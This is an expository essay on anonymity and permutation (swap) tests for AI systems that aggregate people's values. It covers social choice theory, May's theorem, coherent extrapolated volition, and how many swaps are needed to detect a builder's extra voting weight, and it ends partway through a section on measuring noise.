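# Anonymity and permutation tests for AI systems that aggregate people's values

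## Anonymity in social choice and the demand that builders get no extra vote

Social choice theory studies procedures that turn many people's views into one collective result, such as elections, jury verdicts and committee rankings. The field goes back to a dispute between Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France over how to count votes, and it took its modern form in the twentieth century with the economist Kenneth Arrow. Social choice theorists usually write down conditions that a fair procedure should meet, then prove which procedures meet them. One of the most basic conditions is anonymity, which allows the result to depend on what people want but not on who wants it.

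Anonymity matters for AI because some AI systems now act as voting procedures, taking in the judgements or values of many people and returning a single answer, policy or pattern of behaviour. The builders of such a system, meaning the people who design, train, fund or control it, have values of their own, and nobody is better placed to give those values extra weight. Requiring anonymity forbids this in a way that an outsider can check.

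### Profiles, rules and permutations

When a group of n people has a choice to make, a profile is the full list of their inputs, one entry per person, written P = (v₁, …, vₙ). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* writes a vote for the first of two options as 1 and a vote for the second as −1, so a profile of five people might be (1, 1, −1, −1, −1). An aggregation rule F is a function that assigns a collective output to every profile. Majority rule is an aggregation rule, and so is "do whatever person 3 wants".

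On this definition, a rule is only the mapping from inputs to outputs, so two systems that work differently inside implement the same rule if they return the same output on every profile. A person can therefore test a system by feeding in profiles and reading the results, without access to the code. The mapping is defined for a fixed group, so majority rule for two people and majority rule for three are different mappings. The definition doesn't specify who should be in the group.

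A permutation π is a rearrangement of which person holds which entry, and π(P) is the profile after the rearrangement. A rule is anonymous if

F(π(P)) = F(P) for every profile P and every permutation π.

The simplest permutation is a swap, in which two people exchange entries. *May's Theorem*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Georgia, defines anonymity as the condition that the outcome would remain the same if any two voters traded ballots. This condition covers every permutation, since a series of swaps can produce any of them. Five people's entries have 120 possible orders, but only ten pairs of people could swap.

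### A chair with three votes

Suppose a committee of five has to choose between A and B. The chair has three votes and the other members have one each.

| Member | Votes | Wants, before the swap | Wants, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 3 | A | B |
| First member | 1 | A | A |
| Second member | 1 | B | A |
| Third member | 1 | B | B |
| Fourth member | 1 | B | B |
| Result | | A wins, 4 to 3 | B wins, 5 to 2 |

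In both columns, two people want A and three want B. The only difference is that the chair and the second member have traded opinions, yet the committee's decision changes, so the rule is not anonymous.

Only three of the ten possible swaps, those between the chair and a B supporter, change the result, so most swaps would not have revealed the chair's extra votes. In some profiles, no swap would. If four people want A and one wants B, A wins by 6 to 1 when the dissenter is an ordinary member and by 4 to 3 when the dissenter is the chair. A single changed output is therefore enough to refute anonymity, but an unchanged one is only weak evidence for it.

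### Secrecy, neutrality and dictators

In social choice, a voting rule is anonymous if it counts every vote the same, whether or not the votes are secret. A parliament that votes by roll call publishes who voted for what, but its rule can still be anonymous. A rule that counts the first entry on a list twice is not anonymous, even if no entry has a name attached.

Neutrality is the equivalent of anonymity for options. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019) explain in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule* that under anonymity the choice does not depend on the names of the individuals, and under neutrality it does not depend on the names of the alternatives. The committee above has a neutral rule, because reversing all five votes would reverse the decision. A rule that adopts a change only with two thirds in favour is anonymous but not neutral. Sometimes people want this,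 as with the presumption of innocence in a jury trial. An AI system that needs broad agreement to act but little agreement to hold back would deliberately break neutrality without favouring any person.

A rule that meets both anonymity and neutrality must sometimes declare a tie. If one person wants x and another wants y, any single answer favours either a person or an option. A system that must always give one answer therefore needs a way to break ties. A fixed tie-break violates one condition or the other, and a coin toss meets both only in the sense that the odds are equal.

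The ban on dictators in Arrow's impossibility theorem is much weaker than anonymity. It excludes only a person whose preference becomes the group's preference whatever everyone else wants. The chair with three votes is not a dictator, because the other four members can outvote the chair 4 to 3. But the chair loses only if all four vote the other way, so the chair's side wins in fifteen of the sixteen ways they can vote. A builder with that much sway over an AI system would not count as a dictator either, so the ban is of little use here.

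### May's theorem

When there are two options, majority rule is the only aggregation rule that satisfies anonymity and three other conditions, as Kenneth May (1952) proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. The other three are that the rule returns a definite output for every possible profile (universal domain), that it is neutral, and that it is positively responsive, meaning that if an option is winning or tied and somebody moves towards it, that option wins.

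Counting the possible rules shows how much each condition narrows the choice. Five people who cannot abstain can produce 32 profiles, and each profile can lead to A, B or a tie, so there are 3³² rules, about 1.85 quadrillion. Anonymity requires the output to depend only on how many people want A, from zero to five, which leaves 729 rules. One of them is "always choose A". It is anonymous because it ignores everyone's vote, so a builder who used it to fix the answer in advance would pass any swap test. Neutrality removes it and leaves 27 rules, including one that always declares a tie and one that always picks the minority's choice. Positive responsiveness then leaves only majority rule.

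The proof is similar. Hansen (2009) gives it with abstentions allowed in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, lecture slides named after May's paper. By anonymity, only the vote totals matter. Suppose A and B get equal votes and the rule picks A. If every vote is reversed, the rule must pick B by neutrality. But the totals are unchanged, so by anonymity it must still pick A. This contradiction means that equal votes must give a tie. By positive responsiveness, one more vote for A makes A win, and further votes keep A ahead. By neutrality, the same holds for B.

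The word "independent" in May's title means that none of the four conditions follows from the other three. Hansen illustrates this for anonymity with majority voting in which one person's vote counts twice. This rule gives an answer on every profile, is neutral and responds positively to everyone, so checking only those three conditions would not reveal the extra vote.

With three or more options, the theorem no longer singles out one rule. Horan and colleagues note that many rules are then anonymous, neutral and positively responsive, and they cite Peter Fishburn's example of seven people's rankings to show how far such rules can differ. Three people rank the options Y, X, Z, two rank them X, Z, Y, one ranks them X, Y, Z, and one ranks them Z, Y, X. Borda's method gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so X wins with 9 points to Y's 8 and Z's 4. But four of the seven prefer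 Y to X, and four prefer Y to Z, so a rule that chooses the option that wins every pairwise contest picks Y. Both methods give the same result if people swap rankings with each other. Checking for anonymity can therefore show that a system treats the seven people equally, but not whether it should have picked X or Y.

Not everyone accepts that weights should be equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey: when some people have more at stake in a decision than others, the rule that maximises total utility weights each person in proportion to their stake. This is a serious argument against equal weights, but a poor one for giving builders extra weight. Builders would have to show that they have more at stake than the others on the list, and having written the code does not show that.

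### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) gave an early and unusually explicit statement in the AI literature of the demand that builders get no extra vote. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), asks what a machine far more intelligent than any human should be built to do. Its answer, usually shortened to CEV, is that the machine should act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together, in so far as those wishes agree. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B. The machine would work out something like this for everyone and act where the results cohere. A strong and settled wish of a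 few can outweigh a confused preference of many, so the process is not a head count.

Two of the design goals matter here. The first is to avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind. Yudkowsky wrote that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". The second is to give people alive today no motive to fight over the machine's starting conditions.

Both goals depend on something like anonymity. If the builders' wishes counted for more, every faction would have a reason to become the builders or to stop its rivals from becoming them. Under an anonymous rule, a change in who builds the system amounts to a permutation of people, which does not change the result. Yudkowsky argued for this with an imaginary man called Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Other people have no reason to advise a designer to listen to Dennis, and they cannot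 recommend themselves instead, because Yudkowsky proposed to delete each adviser's own name from the advice before reading it. However, an adviser could still favor the builders without naming anyone, by recommending "Give control to whoever writes the code."

He also imagined programmers from al-Qaeda who honestly feared making a mistake, and concluded that he should follow whatever advice one would want them to follow. He reasoned that they could not hope to persuade him to consult only Muslims, so the best they could ask was that he consult everybody.

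Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, makes a similar argument about agreeing in advance. Before anyone has computed the results, Alice can't give Carol and Dennis a good reason to support a machine that follows her wishes over Bob's, so the obvious choice to agree on is a machine that follows everyone's wishes together.

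Giving builders no extra vote removes the hope of extra weight as a motive to fight, but people can still disagree about the rule. If they foresee that Borda's method would give X and pairwise contests would give Y, they still have something to fight over. Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He wrote that the programmers must choose the starting point, and that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He said he honestly did not know whether well-meaning and cautious projects would have anything left to fight over.

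### Why a promise is not enough

A builder's assurance that everyone counts the same is weak evidence for an outsider. A dishonest builder would give the same assurance, and an honest one may be wrong, because extra weight can enter a system without anyone intending it. Yudkowsky's safety rule was to trust nothing, including his own designs, until he saw that it worked, and people outside the project have less information than he did.

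The second design goal gives another reason. Rival groups will stop competing for control only if each believes that control brings the others no advantage, and they cannot inspect a private resolution to be fair, however sincere it is. Arbital mentions setting up commitment mechanisms and checks and balances early, so that whoever eventually builds the system still holds to the agreed aim. A swap test could be one such check. Both sides can agree beforehand on what would count as a failure, and anyone can reproduce a failure by entering the same opinions, changing who holds them, and seeing that the output changes.

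Nobody has built CEV, and Arbital advises against it as the target for a first advanced system. The working method of aggregating human judgements today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people two or more answers from a language model to the same request and ask which is better. They use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer and score new answers accordingly. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. RLHF fits the definition of an aggregation rule because it turns many people's judgements into one way of behaving. Unlike CEV, it uses what a particular group of people preferred when asked, without extrapolating. Nobody writes the rule down, either. If a committee gave its chair three votes, a reader could find that in the bylaws, but a trained network has no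 such line, so an outsider who suspects that some people count for more has to change the inputs and see what happens to the output.

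## Deciding what to swap and what to hold fixed

Swapping two people's inputs is simple when each input is a vote for A or B. But an AI system usually has more information about each person, such as a name, a job title, a statement in their own words, or a long history of conversations. A tester has to choose which of these to swap and which to hold fixed, and different choices reveal different kinds of favouritism.

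### Three kinds of swap

A record (a, v, z) is everything the system holds about one person, where a is the person's name, v is their values, and z is everything else, such as job, writing style and amount of data. Suppose Alice's record is first on the list and Bob's is second.

| | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Original list | Alice, Alice's values, Alice's other attributes | Bob, Bob's values, Bob's other attributes |
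| Order swap | Bob, Bob's values, Bob's other attributes | Alice, Alice's values, Alice's other attributes |
| Name swap | Bob, Alice's values, Alice's other attributes | Alice, Bob's values, Bob's other attributes |
| Value swap | Alice, Bob's values, Alice's other attributes | Bob, Alice's values, Bob's other attributes |

An order swap rearranges whole records without changing them, so it can reveal extra weight given to a place on the list. A name swap exchanges only names, titles or other identity labels, so it can reveal extra weight given to "Professor" or to a particular person. A value swap exchanges only the two people's values. It can reveal extra weight given to a job, a writing style or a large amount of data, as well as to a position or a name, because each person's values move to a record that differs in all these ways.

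The value swap is therefore the broadest test, but a failure doesn't show which attribute caused it. The order and name swaps help identify it. If the output changes under a value swap but not under an order or name swap, the likely cause is something in z.

A system can fail a name-swap test even if it gives everyone's genuine records equal weight. Suppose it guards against impostors by discounting any record whose name doesn't fit its contents. Putting Bob's name on Alice's letters would trigger the discount and could change the output.

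### Why ballots need only one swap

These distinctions disappear in a plain ballot, where a voter is identified only by position in the list. Suppose three voters cast the votes (A, B, B). An order swap moves the first voter's record to second place and the second voter's to first, which gives (B, A, B). A value swap leaves both voters where they are and exchanges their votes, which also gives (B, A, B). The lists are identical, so no rule could respond differently to the two swaps.

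When the records carry names, swapping their order and swapping their values give different lists. If Ann votes A and Ben votes B, an order swap gives (Ben: B, Ann: A), where Ann still votes A. A value swap gives (Ann: B, Ben: A), where she votes B. A builder who shuffles the list and sees the same output has shown only that position doesn't matter. This doesn't show that the system is anonymous, because it could still count Ann's vote ten times wherever she appears.

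### Dennis without his name

Dennis, who wants to own the world, is a good test of what a name swap can do. Yudkowsky's proposal to delete advisers' own names from their advice is an informal name swap. It turns both "Give the world to Dennis" and "Give the world to Alice" into "Give the world to ___," so exchanging the names can't change what the designer does.

Dennis can get round this by describing himself instead of naming himself, and so could the builders. Suppose he is the only lighthouse keeper in a group of three, and he advises that the wishes of lighthouse keepers should count three times because they look after everyone else. The advice contains no name and is general in form. Banning descriptions that fit only one person wouldn't help much, because the builders could choose a description that fits several people, including all the builders.

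Suppose a designer takes this advice, and the three people have to decide whether a beach should be private or public. Dennis, the lighthouse keeper, wants it private, and his wish counts three times. Alice and Carol want it public, so private wins by 3 to 2. If the tester swaps the names of Dennis and Alice, the lighthouse keeper's record now says "Alice", but it still holds the wish for a private beach and still counts three times, so the result stays the same. If the tester swaps their values instead, the lighthouse keeper wants a public beach, and public wins by 4 to 1. One person out of three wanted a private beach both times, so the result must have changed because of who wanted it.

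### Weights that may be legitimate

A system would also fail the value swap if its designer gave lighthouse keepers more weight for a good reason, such as when the group was voting on the lighthouse. A changed output shows that some attribute affects a person's weight, but the tester must also decide whether it should. CEV shows why, since Yudkowsky wanted builders to have no extra vote but also wanted some wishes to count for more than others.

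Yudkowsky used four properties of a wish to decide how much it counts. Strength includes how strongly people feel and how settled their philosophy is. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a man wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain indignantly if he didn't. Spread is unpredictability, as when he has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow and nobody can work out whether he will. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree, and at a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

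In the 2004 text, a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but a value swap can be illustrated with invented numbers. Take 100 people, of whom 10 want A with a weight of 1 each, 60 want B with a weight of 0.1 each, and 30 don't care. A wins by 10 to 6. If the tester swaps the choices of one A supporter and one B supporter but not their weights, A's lead shrinks to 9.1 to 6.9. After three such swaps, B wins by 8.7 to 7.3, so the rule fails the test even though it gives no weight to anyone's identity.

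The swap is mistaken because strength and muddle are properties of the wish and should move with it. If the strong wish for A moves to the B supporter's record with its weight of 1, and the weak wish for B moves to the A supporter's record with its weight of 0.1, the totals stay at 10 and 6.

A person's stakes come from her circumstances, so they should stay with her when her values are swapped. A resident whose house may flood has more to lose from a bad flood plan, whichever plan she prefers. If the tester moved her preference to someone on a hill, a rule that weights people by their stakes would rightly give it less weight. The tester should therefore swap values only between people with equal stakes, and require anonymity only for those permutations.

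The 2004 text doesn't settle which grounds are legitimate. While writing it, Yudkowsky moved his rules about coherence out of the starting design and made them features that a later process might adopt. He feared that a constant need for compromise would make the programmers' first choices too hard to undo.

There is also a serious objection to counting how strongly people hold their wishes. Arbital presents this as a protection for minorities, because a small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it if nobody else cares much. But a 2023 note in the same article gives Thomas Cederborg's objection to a form of bargaining in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if talks fail. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, this hell is 100 times as bad as a heaven is good, and the other 99% would each create a heaven for all. For the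 majority, failed talks are worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. The 1% can therefore demand almost everything in return for doing no harm. This procedure passes every value swap in which each wish keeps its strength, so a builder who counts strength has to defend that choice separately.

Wisdom is a more tempting reason to give some people's values more weight, and a more dangerous one. When a reader asked Yudkowsky whether a wise minority might deserve to set the goal, he replied that if programmers wrote their own criteria of wisdom and kindness into the system, "that is taking over the world by proxy". He thought that even if humankind did decide to weight wisdom, a majority of people's extrapolated wishes would have to decide how to judge it.

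A commenter on Arbital's article argued for something close to extra weight for builders. If CEV is meant to prevent conflict, the commenter said, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence to have no reason to defect, whereas equal weights would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator. This is a problem for anyone who defends equal weights only as a way to keep the peace. But weighting people by their current power would bring back the motive to fight that CEV was meant to remove.

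### A sample declaration

Before running any swap, the tester should write down which attributes the system is allowed to weigh. A builder who could choose them afterwards could explain away almost any failure as a difference in stakes. Here is a declaration for an imaginary system that reads statements from 200 residents and chooses one of three flood plans for their town, where some of the system's builders also live.

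| Part of the record | May it carry weight? | Treatment in a value swap |
|---|---|---|
| Place on the list | No | Stays |
| Name, title and employer | No | Stays |
| Role in building or funding the system | No | Stays |
| Writing style, length of statement, amount of data | No | Stays |
| Preferred plan | It is the value itself | Moves |
| Strength of preference, which each resident rates from 1 to 5 | Yes | Moves with the preferred plan |
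| Muddle, which the tester measures with the same questions for everyone | Yes | Moves with the preferred plan |
| Home inside or outside the flood zone | Yes | Stays, and the tester exchanges only residents with the same answer |

The condition on muddle is there because builders often have better data on insiders, which can make insiders' wishes look less muddled and less spread out than other people's. The declaration takes the list of 200 residents as given, and a resident who isn't on it has no record to swap.

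Each permitted ground for treating people differently reduces the number of swaps available. If two of five residents live in the flood zone, only four of the ten possible swaps remain: one between the two people inside and three among those outside. If the two inside are also the only builders, no remaining swap exchanges a builder with a non-builder, and the system could give builders any weight and still pass. The tester can fix this by inventing a non-builder with a home in the flood zone. It's worth checking before the test that at least one permitted swap exchanges a builder with a non-builder.

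### Exchanging welfare levels

Swapping people's wishes along with the strength of each wish assumes that a 4 from Alice is as strong as a 4 from Bob. The same assumption arises in welfare economics, which ranks outcomes by how well off they leave people. Welfare economists describe an outcome by a list of welfare levels, one for each person, and permute those levels instead of votes. Anonymity then means that (3, 1) and (1, 3) are equally good, because they differ only in who has the 3.

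The Suppes–Sen grading principle combines this idea with the view that more welfare is better. It is named after Suppes (1966, *Some formal models of grading principles*) and the economist Amartya Sen. In the version in *Rank-dominance in income distributions*, an outcome x is graded higher than y if some permutation σ of the individuals gives x(i) ≥ y(σ(i)) for every person i. Suppose x gives Alice, Bob and Carol (5, 1, 3) and y gives them (0, 4, 2). Bob is worse off under x, so a rule that approves a change only if nobody loses can't prefer x. But sorted from best off to worst off, x is 5, 3, 1 and y is 4, 2, 0, so x is higher at every position.

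The principle leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked. For example, the best-off person does better in (5, 1) than in (2, 3), but the worst-off person does better in (2, 3), so no permutation makes one outcome at least as good for everyone as the other.

Where the principle does rank outcomes, it compares one person's welfare with another's, and people's preferences alone don't give a common scale for doing so. Suppose x gives Alice and Bob (3, 1) and y gives them (0, 2). Sorted from lowest to highest, x is (1, 3) and y is (0, 2), so x is higher in both places and the principle ranks it above y. If we double all of Bob's numbers, his preferences don't change, and he still prefers y. But x is now (3, 2) and y is (0, 4), and the principle no longer ranks them. A plain vote avoids this problem because a vote for A is the same mark whoever casts it.

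Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, went further and derived a complete ranking from an equal chance of being anyone. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, reconstructs the argument, which Harsanyi and William Vickrey put forward independently. An observer knows how well off each position in society is but not which one will be his, and he gives each the same probability. In the standard theory of choice under risk, the value of a gamble is the average of its possible utilities, so the observer ranks outcomes by mean utility. He prefers (5, 1), with a mean of 3, to (2, 3), with a mean of 2.5, whereas the Suppes–Sen principle left these two outcomes unranked.

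Vickrey and Harsanyi disagreed about what to swap. Vickrey's observer might receive anyone's income but keeps his own tastes. From 1955 on, Harsanyi's observer also takes on the tastes of the person whose place he occupies. Suppose one outcome puts Bob, who hates noise, in a flat above a concert hall. An observer who loves concerts and keeps his own tastes would see the flat as a benefit. Mongin doubts that such an observer is impartial enough to support a moral judgement. The same doubt applies to an AI builder who asks what he would want if he had a user's income or job but kept his own opinions.

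Mongin is also sceptical of Harsanyi's version. It relies on a much-criticised principle, that ignorance means equal probabilities, to get from "the observer doesn't know who he is" to "every position is equally likely". It also needs all observers to agree on comparisons such as whether it is better to be Alice in one outcome or Bob in another. Without that agreement, each observer has his own formula. Mongin concludes that the theorem can't fully derive utilitarianism from impartiality.

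A tester should exchange the ratings people gave, before the builder converts them to a common scale. The conversion also sets people's weights, because doubling Bob's numbers doubles his effect on the mean. If the system secretly doubles Bob's ratings, a 4 from Alice becomes an 8 when the tester moves it to Bob's record, and the output may change. If the tester exchanges the converted numbers instead, the doubling has already happened and the swap can't expose it.

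### Outputs that mention people

A flood plan is one output for the whole town, so it should stay the same when residents trade values. Other outputs, such as a rota, a division of money or a list of who gets a flat, mention particular people. When two people trade values, their places in these outputs should swap too.

Suppose a system has one portion of fish and one of soup to serve to Alice and Bob. Alice wants the fish and Bob wants the soup, so the system gives each of them what they want. If we swap their values, so that Alice wants the soup and Bob wants the fish, the system should swap the dishes too. If it still gave Alice the fish, its output would be unchanged, but it would be ignoring what people want.

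In mathematical terms, an output that stays the same is invariant, and one that moves with the people is equivariant. The equivariance condition is

F(π(P)) = π(F(P)),

where π on the right-hand side exchanges the people in the output. If the output mentions nobody, π leaves it alone and the condition reduces to anonymity.

The dinner above wouldn't expose a system that always gives Alice first pick, because both people get their choice before and after the swap. The favouritism shows only when they want the same thing. If both want the fish, swapping their wishes leaves the input unchanged, so the system gives the fish to Alice again. Equivariance requires the fish to go to Bob after the swap, so the system fails. Any system that always gives the fish to the same person would fail in the same way. To pass, the system can split both portions or, as with a tied vote, toss a coin.

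When a tester swaps two people's wishes, the tester should also swap their names wherever they appear in those wishes. Suppose Alice's wish is "fish for Alice" and Bob's is "soup for Bob". If the tester copied these word for word into each other's records, neither person would be asking for their own meal. A system that lets people choose only their own meal would have no request to act on, so its output might change without any favouritism. With the names swapped too, Bob asks for fish for Bob. A wish about Carol, who isn't part of the swap, still refers to Carol. If Alice and Dennis are swapped, Dennis's wish to own the world becomes Alice's wish that Alice own the world. A system passes if it refuses both requests and fails if it grants Dennis's but refuses Alice's.

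Economists have used "anonymity" for two different conditions on rankings of outcomes. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, reserve "Anonymity" for the condition that an outcome is exactly as good after people trade places within it. Their "Permutation Invariance" requires only that the ranking of two outcomes stay the same when people trade places in the same way in both, and they note that Sen called this condition anonymity.

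With two people and a ranking that compares every pair of outcomes, anonymity and permutation invariance are equivalent. If (3, 1) ranked above (1, 3), swapping the people in both outcomes would put (1, 3) above (3, 1), a contradiction, so the two must be equally good. The abstract of *Permutation-invariant social welfare orders are anonymous* (2025) reports that the equivalence also holds for infinite populations, as long as the ranking is complete.

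Permutation Invariance and Anonymity differ when a ranking leaves some pairs unranked. Consider a system that ranks one outcome above another only if somebody gains and nobody loses. It treats everyone alike, so it satisfies Permutation Invariance. But it can't rank (3, 1) against (1, 3), so it doesn't treat them as equally good and fails Anonymity. Goodman and Lederman point out that such a ranking also can't put an outcome that benefits any finite number of people above one that benefits a single other person. A builder could truthfully call this system anonymous in Sen's sense, even though it couldn't rank helping a thousand people above helping one other person.

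## Running a swap test on a finished system

Once a tester has declared which attributes may carry weight, the rest of the test needs only a way to feed lists of records into the system and read what comes out. The steps are:

1. Choose the profiles. The tester can write them by hand, generate them at random or take them from a survey.
2. Choose the swaps, from among those that the declaration permits.
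3. Fix a distance between outputs, so that "the output changed" has a definite meaning.
4. Run each original profile twice, to see how much the output varies when nothing has changed.
5. Run each swapped profile, also twice.
6. Calculate a p-value, which is the chance of seeing differences at least as large as the observed ones if the swaps had no effect.
7. Put an upper bound on the violation rate, which is the share of trials in which a swap changes the output.

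If the system picks one of a few options, the distance can be 0 for the same option and 1 for a different one. A system that returns probabilities allows a finer measure. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (Hornischer and Terzopoulou, 2025) checked neural networks for anonymity on 400 profiles with 50 permutations each, and also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a swap moves a system's confidence in A from 90% to 60%, A still wins and the 0-or-1 distance is 0, but the divergence is 0.23. For free text, somebody has to judge whether two answers recommend the same thing, preferably without knowing which answer came from the swapped profile. When the output mentions people, the tester exchanges the two people's places in the original output before comparing.

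### What a clean result is worth

Suppose for now that the system has no randomness, so that one run of each profile is enough and any changed output is a failure. If a share p of the trials the tester might draw would fail, then n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, this has to be 0.05 or less, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p when p is small,

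because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p.

The same formula bounds the violation rate when every test passes. If the rate were above 3/n, n tests would all pass less than 5% of the time, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. After 300 passes, that bound is about 1%. The approximation is rough for small samples. For example, it gives 30% after ten passes, when the exact bound is 26%.

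The bound applies only to the kind of trial that the tester drew, and this restriction can make it almost worthless.

### A builder with eleven votes

For example, a two-way majority vote might give the builder 11 votes and each of the other 100 people one. Each person's opinion is decided by a fair coin toss. The tester swaps the builder's opinion with someone else's and checks whether the result changes.

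The swap can change the result only if the two people disagree, which happens half the time. Suppose the builder wants A and the other person wants B, and let M be the number of A supporters minus the number of B supporters among the remaining 99 people. A's lead is M + 11 − 1 = M + 10 before the swap and M − 10 after it, so the result changes only if M lies between −10 and 10. Because 99 is odd, M must be one of the ten odd values from −9 to 9, which means that 45 to 54 of the 99 people support A. The chance of that is about 69%. Halving it gives about a 34% chance that a swap changes the result, and eight such swaps give a 95% chance of catching the builder.

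With 100,001 people, M still has to take one of the same ten values, but each value now has a probability of only about √(2/(π × 99,999)), or 0.25%. Their combined probability is about 2.5%, and half of that is about 1.3%, so the tester needs 236 swaps.

That calculation assumes the tester knows whom to suspect. If the tester draws both people at random, only 2 pairs in 100,001 include the builder, and the failure rate drops to about one in four million.

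| Trial | Failure rate, 101 people | Trials for 95% | Failure rate, 100,001 people | Trials for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the builder with a random person | 34% | 8 | 1.3% | 236 |
| Swap two random people | 0.7% | about 440 | 0.000025% | about 12 million |
| Reshuffle everybody's opinions | 34% | 8 | 1.3% | about 240 |

A tester who ran 300 random pairs on the larger group would almost certainly see no failures and could truthfully report a violation rate below 1%, even though the builder still had eleven votes.

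When several builders have extra votes, swapping them as a group can reveal it in fewer trials than swapping one at a time. Suppose ten builders among the 100,001 people have two votes each. Swapping one of them with an outsider changes the result in about 0.13% of random profiles, so the tester needs about 2,400 trials. The tester can instead give all ten builders one opinion and ten outsiders the opposite one, then exchange the two groups' opinions. This changes the result in 2.5% of trials, so 118 trials are enough.

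### Reshuffling everybody

The last row of the table shows that a random permutation of all 100,001 opinions works as well as a swap aimed at the builder, even though the tester doesn't know who the builder is. The permutation changes the builder's opinion half the time, without changing the total number of A supporters. A random pair swap almost always leaves the builder out.

Computer scientists have studied this test as part of property testing, which is research on how few inputs one must try to find out whether an unknown function has some property. They call an anonymous rule for a two-option vote a symmetric function. *Attribute Estimation and Testing Quasi-Symmetry* (Majewski and Pippenger, 2007) gives a test in which each repetition draws a random profile, draws a second at random from the profiles with the same number of A votes, and compares the two outputs. If the function differs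 from every symmetric function on at least a share ε of profiles, then (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) repetitions miss this with probability at most δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 300 repetitions, or 600 runs, however many people the system serves.

The test fails at least as often as the share of profiles whose output would have to change to make the system anonymous. An anonymous rule gives the same output on all profiles with the same number of A votes. Suppose that, within one such group of profiles, the system gives its less common output on a share m, where m is at most a half. Making the rule anonymous there would mean changing the output on that share. Two profiles drawn at random from the group get different outputs with probability 2m(1 − m), which is at least m. Averaging over all the groups gives the result. For the builder with eleven votes among 100,001 people, the share of profiles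 to change is itself about 1.3%, so the general formula also gives about 240 repetitions.

The test can't establish exact anonymity. Majewski and Pippenger point out that a function that returns 0 everywhere is symmetric, but confirming its symmetry would require trying every profile except the two unanimous ones, since any untried profile might be the exception. That means 2ⁿ − 2 profiles, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for 101 people.

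If a reshuffle changes the output, the tester can find out who caused the change with relatively few more runs. Any reshuffle of 100,001 people can be broken down into a chain of at most 100,000 single swaps. The output differs between the two ends of the chain, so the tester runs the system on the profile in the middle, keeps the half whose ends still disagree, and repeats. Seventeen runs narrow the change down to one swap. In the eleven-vote system that swap always includes the builder, because exchanging two ordinary voters never changes the result. After two or three such searches, one person keeps appearing in the swaps. Majewski and Pippenger use the same halving to find an input on which a function depends.

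An outsider may have only a record of past profiles and decisions, with no way to choose the inputs. *On Active and Passive Testing* (Alon, Hod and Weinstein, 2013) shows that testing symmetry from random examples takes a number of examples proportional to the fourth root of the number of people, so going from a hundred people to a million multiplies the required record by ten. To reveal a violation, the record has to contain two profiles with the same number of A votes and different results, and such pairs get rarer as the group grows. The paper also covers functions that are symmetric apart from k special inputs, as when a charter openly gives a chair and a treasurer extra powers and the tester wants to know whether everyone else counts equally. If the tester can choose any profile, the number of profiles needed depends on k but not on the size of the group.

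### Near-tied profiles

A tester can detect extra votes in far fewer trials with a nearly tied profile than with random opinions. Suppose 50,001 people, including the builder, want A and 50,000 want B. With the builder's 11 votes, A wins by 50,011 to 50,000. If the tester swaps the builder's opinion with any B supporter's, B wins by 50,010 to 50,001. This takes one swap, compared with 236 trials using random profiles, and it would expose any builder with three or more votes. Randomly reshuffling everyone's opinions in this profile changes the result half the time, so five reshuffles give a 97% chance of detection. Swapping randomly chosen pairs of people would still take about 300,000 trials.

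Using real opinions can make the test less sensitive. If the tester took profiles from a survey in which 60% of people favoured A, A would typically lead by about 20,000 votes, and no practical number of swaps would reveal a difference of eleven votes.

An AI system may not have an obvious tally, so the tester has to find its near ties by experiment. The tester starts with one profile where everyone wants A and another where everyone wants B, and the system should choose the option everyone wants in each. The tester then switches half the people from A to B, sees which option wins, and keeps halving the gap between the closest profiles that give different results. Again it takes about 17 runs to reach two profiles that differ in one person's opinion and give different results. This works if extra support for an option never hurts it, which the tester should check too.

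A failure at a near tie shows that the builder has extra weight, but not that the weight often changes the winner. Among random profiles, the eleven votes give a different winner from an equal count only 1.3% of the time. The tester should report the failure rate at near ties separately from the rate among random profiles.

### Measuring noise

A language model can give different answers to the same input, especially when the options are nearly tied, so a changed answer after one swap may be due to chance. To account for this, testers can run the original profile twice and check whether an original run and a swapped run disagree more often than two original runs do.

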